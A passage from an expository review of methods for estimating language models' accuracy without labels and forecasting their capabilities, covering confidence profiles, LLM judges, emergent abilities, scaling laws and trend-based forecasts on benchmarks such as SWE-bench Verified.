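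Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested the profile on one of these in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, AEBench, compares 12 label-free estimation methods on 10 datasets, using the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

OpenAI's warning about calibration also applied here. Estimating accuracy from average confidence gave a mean error of 28.7 points overall and 17.8 on MMLU, where the error had been between 5 and 9 points in 2023. Temperature scaling reduced the overall error only to 19.2 points. The confidence profile gave much smaller errors, between 3.4 and 3.9 points with three kinds of meta-model and 9.7 with a neural network.

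Guessing the average, however, had an error of 3.5 points. The best single method in the study, which used other measures of uncertainty, had an error of 3.4. Hu and colleagues conclude that their uncertainty measures perform best, but they lead by only 0.1 points over a method that doesn't use the test questions at all. Guessing did so well because the labelled examples and the test questions came from the same dataset, so the model's accuracy on one was a good guide to its accuracy on the other.

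The more relevant test trained each method on one dataset and applied it to another. Some transfers worked well, especially between similar tasks. The best method was off by 3.9 points when transferring from one half of the trivia collection TriviaQA to the other, but by 20 to 26 points between TriviaQA and SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The profile was not the best method for any pair. This test is harder than the one in 2023, where the meta-model learned from dozens of datasets at once. Its results suggest that the variety of labelled datasets matters a great deal.

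Other evidence is more favourable to the idea. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied questions such as whether a patient has diabetes, given a row of facts about the person. The first author is Kevin Ren of Cornell Tech, not Xiang Ren. They ran four models, including GPT-4o, on 316 such tasks built from 31 datasets. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

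The spread of the model's risk scores was the best simple predictor of success. On the 31 main tasks, it explained 60.5% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. If a model gives nearly everyone the same risk score, its scores probably reflect nothing useful in the data. The researchers then fed 201 percentiles of the scores to XGBoost, almost the same method as in 2023, and found that the full distribution was more informative than the spread alone.

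The most promising tasks had scores bunched near 0 and 1 for GPT-4o-mini, but spread widely over the range for Llama. This difference supports the 2023 decision to train a separate meta-model for each language model.

Asking the models to rate their own ability from a description of the task worked less well. The ratings had some predictive value for GPT-4o and almost none for the smaller models. Success on other questions about the same dataset was also a poor predictor. Ren and colleagues recommend using the score distribution to screen out unpromising tasks, but advise checking against labelled data when the consequences are serious.

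Screening requires only ranking the options correctly, which can be easier than estimating each one's accuracy. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used a second model to predict which answers were wrong. They then ranked 15 cities by how well a classifier would detect offensive tweets from each, and 15 product categories by how well it would judge reviews. The rankings were more reliable when the predicted errors matched the real ones and when the true accuracies were far apart. Ranking mistakes matter less when the accuracies are close.

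### Estimating accuracy for a new model

The 2023 method also needs labelled results from the same language model, so users must start again with every new release. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, try to avoid this by training one evaluator on a pool of reference models and adapting it to each new model. They tested it on image classification and on turning questions into database queries. Their method compares the new task with the model's training data, which makes it hard to use on commercial language models because their developers rarely publish that data.

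*Operadic consistency* (2026) takes a simpler approach, scoring how consistent a model's outputs are on questions that require several steps of reasoning. A straight line relating this score to accuracy, fitted to 11 models, predicted a twelfth model's accuracy to within about 3 points on average. But the line has to be fitted separately for each dataset, using the 11 models' accuracy on it. Measuring that accuracy requires an answer key, and anyone who has the key could mark the twelfth model's answers directly. The method therefore doesn't help with a new task, though it is useful where the models' scores are public and the answer key is secret.

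Another difficulty is that most leading commercial models no longer give users the token probabilities that a confidence profile requires, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. Their method, XCONF, prompts the model to state its confidence, then corrects that figure using a record of the model's graded past work. It finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence and counts how many the model got right. It then shows the model some of this record, prompts it for a revised confidence, and averages the two numbers.

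Zhang and colleagues tested four models on nine benchmarks, including programming and multi-step computer tasks. In 23 of 24 comparisons, XCONF's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as a standard method that compares ten separate answers to the same question, and XCONF used a tenth of the computation. It scores single answers, not whole datasets, and it still needs labels, although these can come from work that somebody was going to check anyway.

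### Spending a few labels well

If an evaluator can afford some labels, confidence can help decide where to use them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, sort a model's answers into bands by stated confidence, mark a random sample from each band, and combine the results:

$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_{j} \pi_j \hat{\theta}_j$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of all answers in band $j$ and $\hat{\theta}_j$ is the accuracy in the sample from that band. The estimate is right on average even if the stated confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence only determines which band an answer belongs to.

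They simulated this with GPT-5.5 on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, where its true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 labels divided among the confidence bands in proportion to their size, the RMSE was 2.46 points. Random sampling would have an RMSE of about 2.8 points with 200 labels, and would need roughly 250 to do as well. Giving every band the same number of labels raised the RMSE to 4.56 points, worse than random sampling, because most of GPT-5.5's answers fall in one band.

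A second language model could mark the answers instead, but it makes mistakes, and correcting for them takes human labels. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of the right answers, a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones and a share $q$ of all answers, the true accuracy is

$$\theta = \frac{q - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 50% of wrong ones and 80% of all answers. The accuracy is then (80 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 75%. If the judge really accepts 54% of wrong answers, the accuracy is 72%, so a small error in that rate noticeably changes the estimate.

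Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of judge and judged model. Only six pairings needed fewer human labels to check the judge than to mark the answers directly, even under favourable assumptions. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have taken four times as many labels as direct marking. When most answers are correct, a judge can score well by accepting nearly every answer, but its verdicts are then little help in estimating how many are wrong.

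### Predicting from a description alone

All these methods require running the model on the new task. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked whether a score can be predicted before the questions exist. Their collection, EVALCAST, has 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers, each with a description of the task and test conditions that leaves out the dataset's name.

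GPT-5 predicted the scores from the descriptions with a mean absolute error of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 for those from 2025. Guessing the average would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. Memory of published results doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's accuracy, since it did about as well on papers that appeared after its training data ended. Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same kind of description, with an error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average.

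An error of 14.8 points is about what one would get by marking six or seven answers. XGBoost's average error in 2023 was much smaller, at 5.9 points, but the EVALCAST scores vary much more than the ones it predicted. Compared with guessing the average, GPT-5 cut the error by about a third and XGBoost cut it by 40%. These figures come from different tasks and models, so the comparison is rough, but a description alone seems to contain a surprising share of the available information.

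GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder, and it was more accurate when the gap between them was larger. Park and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to decide which benchmarks to build first.

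## Do these methods work for models stronger than those already tested?

"Capability forecasting" can mean filling in a tested model's missing scores, predicting how well an untested, larger model will do, or predicting when some model will reach a given score. The 2023 papers mainly fill in missing scores, but Ye and colleagues also ran a few extrapolation tests.

### Hiding the largest models

In one test, Ye and colleagues hid all the three-shot results and trained the predictor on those with zero, one or two shots. In a second, they hid every result for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), and in a third, every result for the largest PaLM model (540 billion). They then repeated each test with a tenth of the hidden results revealed, using these either to choose the predictor's settings or to add to its training data.

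| Hidden results | Nothing revealed: R² (RMSE) | A tenth used to choose settings: R² (RMSE) | A tenth used for training: R² (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-shot results | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.94 (0.06) | 0.95 (0.05) |
| Largest GPT-3 | 0.70 (0.13) | 0.82 (0.10) | 0.88 (0.08) |
| Largest PaLM | 0.15 (0.27) | 0.57 (0.19) | 0.68 (0.17) |

The effect of one more shot was easy to predict, but predictions for the largest PaLM model were only slightly better than guessing its average score on every task would have been (an RMSE of 0.27 versus about 0.29). With an RMSE of 0.27, a forecast of 50% is compatible with a true score of 23% or 77%, which is too vague for most decisions.

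PaLM comes in only three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Hiding the largest leaves two, which is too few to show whether a curve is about to bend. The hidden model is also nearly nine times the size of the next-largest PaLM and larger than any other model in the records. The GPT-3 test was easier in this respect, because the training data still included a 280-billion-parameter Gopher and the largest PaLM. Only the PaLM test resembles predicting the next generation of models, and it covers a single model.

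Revealing a tenth of the results, at most about 160 scores, raises R² to 0.68. Without any scores from the largest PaLM, the predictor can't learn what its yes-or-no input for that model means. With a few, it can estimate how good the model is overall, and a score on one task helps it predict the same task at other numbers of shots. But filling in a tested model's missing scores is easier than predicting an untested model's scores. Using the revealed scores only to choose the predictor's settings still raised R² to 0.57. Ye and colleagues conclude that without these scores, the predictor fits the known models too closely.

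### A few results from a stronger model

Partial results don't always help this much. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 questions. The simplest averages the model's results on 50 random questions. Most of the others also use older models' answers to learn how scores on the chosen questions relate to the full score.

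They tested these methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. When the older and newer models were random draws from the same pool, the best method had an average error of 2.7 points, against 4.8 for the simple average. They then used the weakest half of the models to predict the strongest 30%. The same method's error rose to 12.8 points, while the error of the simple average, which ignores other models, was 4.6.

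This test is severe because it leaves out the models in between, whereas a new release is often a smaller step. BenchPress did better on new releases, but the older models in its test could be as strong as the new one. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also found that most methods made larger errors on models whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed from that of earlier models. Prediction is therefore least reliable for models that are unusually strong or different from earlier ones, whose scores developers most need to know.

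The exception was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which uses older models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

$$\hat{s} = \bar{s}_{\text{sample}} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\bar{g}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{sample}}$ is the new model's score on the $n$ sampled questions out of $N$. The two $\bar{g}$ terms are its predicted scores on the remaining questions and on the sample. Suppose the model scores 70% on the sample, and its predicted scores are 68% on the sample and 64% on the rest. The sample looks 4 points easier than the rest, so on a very large benchmark the estimate falls to 66%. If the predictions are useless, the correction is small or adds some noise, but the estimate still uses the model's real answers. AIPW's error for the stronger models was 4.0 points, and it beat the simple average on 18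 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 questions instead of 50, its advantage almost disappeared.

### Emergent abilities

A new model may also do something that no smaller model could. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of these emergent abilities. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

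Such jumps can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was at fault and suggested trying another. But PaLM, which has a broadly similar design, later succeeded when it was scaled from 62 to 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

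Ye and colleagues found that, on their random split, tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent were almost as predictable as the others, with an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.95. One of the five most predictable tasks was modified arithmetic, which is known for its sudden jump in performance.

These results don't refute Wei and colleagues, because the predictor's training data usually already showed the jump. The same model's scores with other numbers of shots often show whether it can do the task, and another family's results may show the jump at a similar size. Before any model has succeeded at a task, a forecaster has neither kind of evidence. The test that hid the largest PaLM model's results came closer to that situation, and the predictor did badly on it. Ye and colleagues expect that predicting a jump from a task's description alone would also be hard.

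When Ye and colleagues hid all of a family's results on a task, the predictor also sometimes predicted a jump that never happened. They found these cases by looking at predictions with a low R², so the cases don't show how often such false alarms occur.

Wei and colleagues suggest looking for future emergent abilities among the dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Past scores on these tasks are of little use for prediction because they include no successes.

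### Does the jump depend on the marking?

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many emergent abilities are an effect of how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is $p^5$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so gradual improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump in the exact-match score.

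Schaeffer and his co-authors replotted published results with smoother measures and found mostly gradual improvement, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They accepted that some real jumps might exist.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models' loss improved while their scores stayed near chance. But they also pointed to jumps in scores on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. And one could not tell from the loss how large a model had to be before its score rose.

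Later evidence supports part of their objection. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, during training. Accuracy began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. The same was true of two smoother measures, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the probabilities.

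The choice of measure therefore explains some jumps, but probably not all of them. A smoother measure can show early that a model is improving. Forecasting the score itself also requires knowing how the score depends on that measure. For five independent digits the score is $p^5$, but for most tasks nobody has such a formula.

### Forecasting from computing power

Other researchers designed their methods for extrapolation from the start. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen of the research group Epoch AI studied 36 models. He combined each model's size and amount of training data into one number, the computation that a training run with the ideal balance of the two would need to reach the same loss. He fitted an S-shaped curve relating this number to benchmark scores, leaving out the models with the most computation, and tested whether the curve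 predicted their scores.

For overall scores on BIG-bench Hard and MMLU, the average error was 6 points when predicting across a tenfold increase in computation. This is far better than the PaLM result, but an overall score is easier to predict because unexpectedly high and low scores on separate tasks partly cancel out. On individual BIG-bench tasks, more than half of the predictions had errors below 10%, but some were much further off. The method also needs scores that have already started to rise, because if every model is near the bottom of the curve, there is little evidence of where the steep part begins.

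Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models from many families to get more points on the curve. They began with 77 models and a set of ordinary benchmarks, and found that three numbers per model explained about 97% of the variation in scores. Their method links these numbers to computation and to performance on a harder task:

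$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \log\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

Here $S_m$ is the list of ability numbers for model $m$, $C_m$ is the computation used to train it, and $E_m$ is its error rate on the harder task. $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns computation into ability. $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every family, so models from different developers can be used together to fit the second equation.

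With this many models, some apparent jumps became smooth curves that Ruan and colleagues could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) from models weaker than GPT-3.5. But they needed GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks to do so, because their method predicts results on hard tests from results on easier ones. For a new model family, someone therefore has to run the easier tests first.

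*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that most of the relationships it examined between loss and task scores followed no predictable law. Some scores fell as models improved, some showed no trend and some jumped. A law that fit well in one experiment didn't always fit when the training data or the test changed.

One response is to predict the best score achievable with a given amount of computation, instead of a particular model's score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of computation. They fitted this ceiling to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended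 98%.

Competition mathematics was the clearest exception. The estimated ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, as training methods improved. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based only on size would have missed most of this progress. Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared the two periods only where their ranges of computation overlapped, so even the successful forecasts tested whether an old ceiling holds for newer models, but not whether it extends to larger training runs.

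### Forecasting from dates

Developers of leading models rarely disclose how much computation they use, but release dates are public. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, extended the trend over time in the best models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from users choosing between two models' answers. They then used a second curve to convert each predicted rating into a benchmark score.

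In tests on 38 earlier models, this approach had an RMSE of 0.095 for the leading models, compared with 0.125 for predicting scores directly from dates. Some of these tests covered only two months, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of longer forecasts.

The main forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by early 2026 the best models would solve about 55% with a simple set of tools and about 85% with the best available setup. The two predictions differ because the setup affects how many problems a model solves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with the researchers' own simple tools and 62% with the best public system.

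The outcome was between the two forecasts, much closer to the higher one. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the highest scores at the turn of the year. The higher forecast was therefore about 4 points too high, but Pimpale and colleagues had worried that it would be too low. They had ignored the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Missing by 4 points over most of a year is a good result, but this is one benchmark, and scores on it were already well above zero when the forecast was made.

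They were less certain about when models would reach particular scores. Their central estimate for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, the range was August 2025 to May 2033. A small change in a trend's slope can shift the date it reaches a given score by years.

Individual benchmarks also stop being useful once models reach the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

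$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

In this formula, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The leading models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues checked how well a forecast made in September 2024, a date they chose as an especially hard case, would have predicted the following year. It would have slightly underestimated progress, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. Such a small error in a hard case is encouraging. Looking back over the whole period, they found that progress became almost twice as fast around April 2024. The evidence for this acceleration is weak, however, because the same method detected one in 38% of artificial datasets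 that had none.

If the trend continues, the leading models will gain another 1.65 units by October 2028. Ho and colleagues estimate that these models could complete tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because slower growth in computing power could make it too high, and AI systems that speed up AI research could make it too low.
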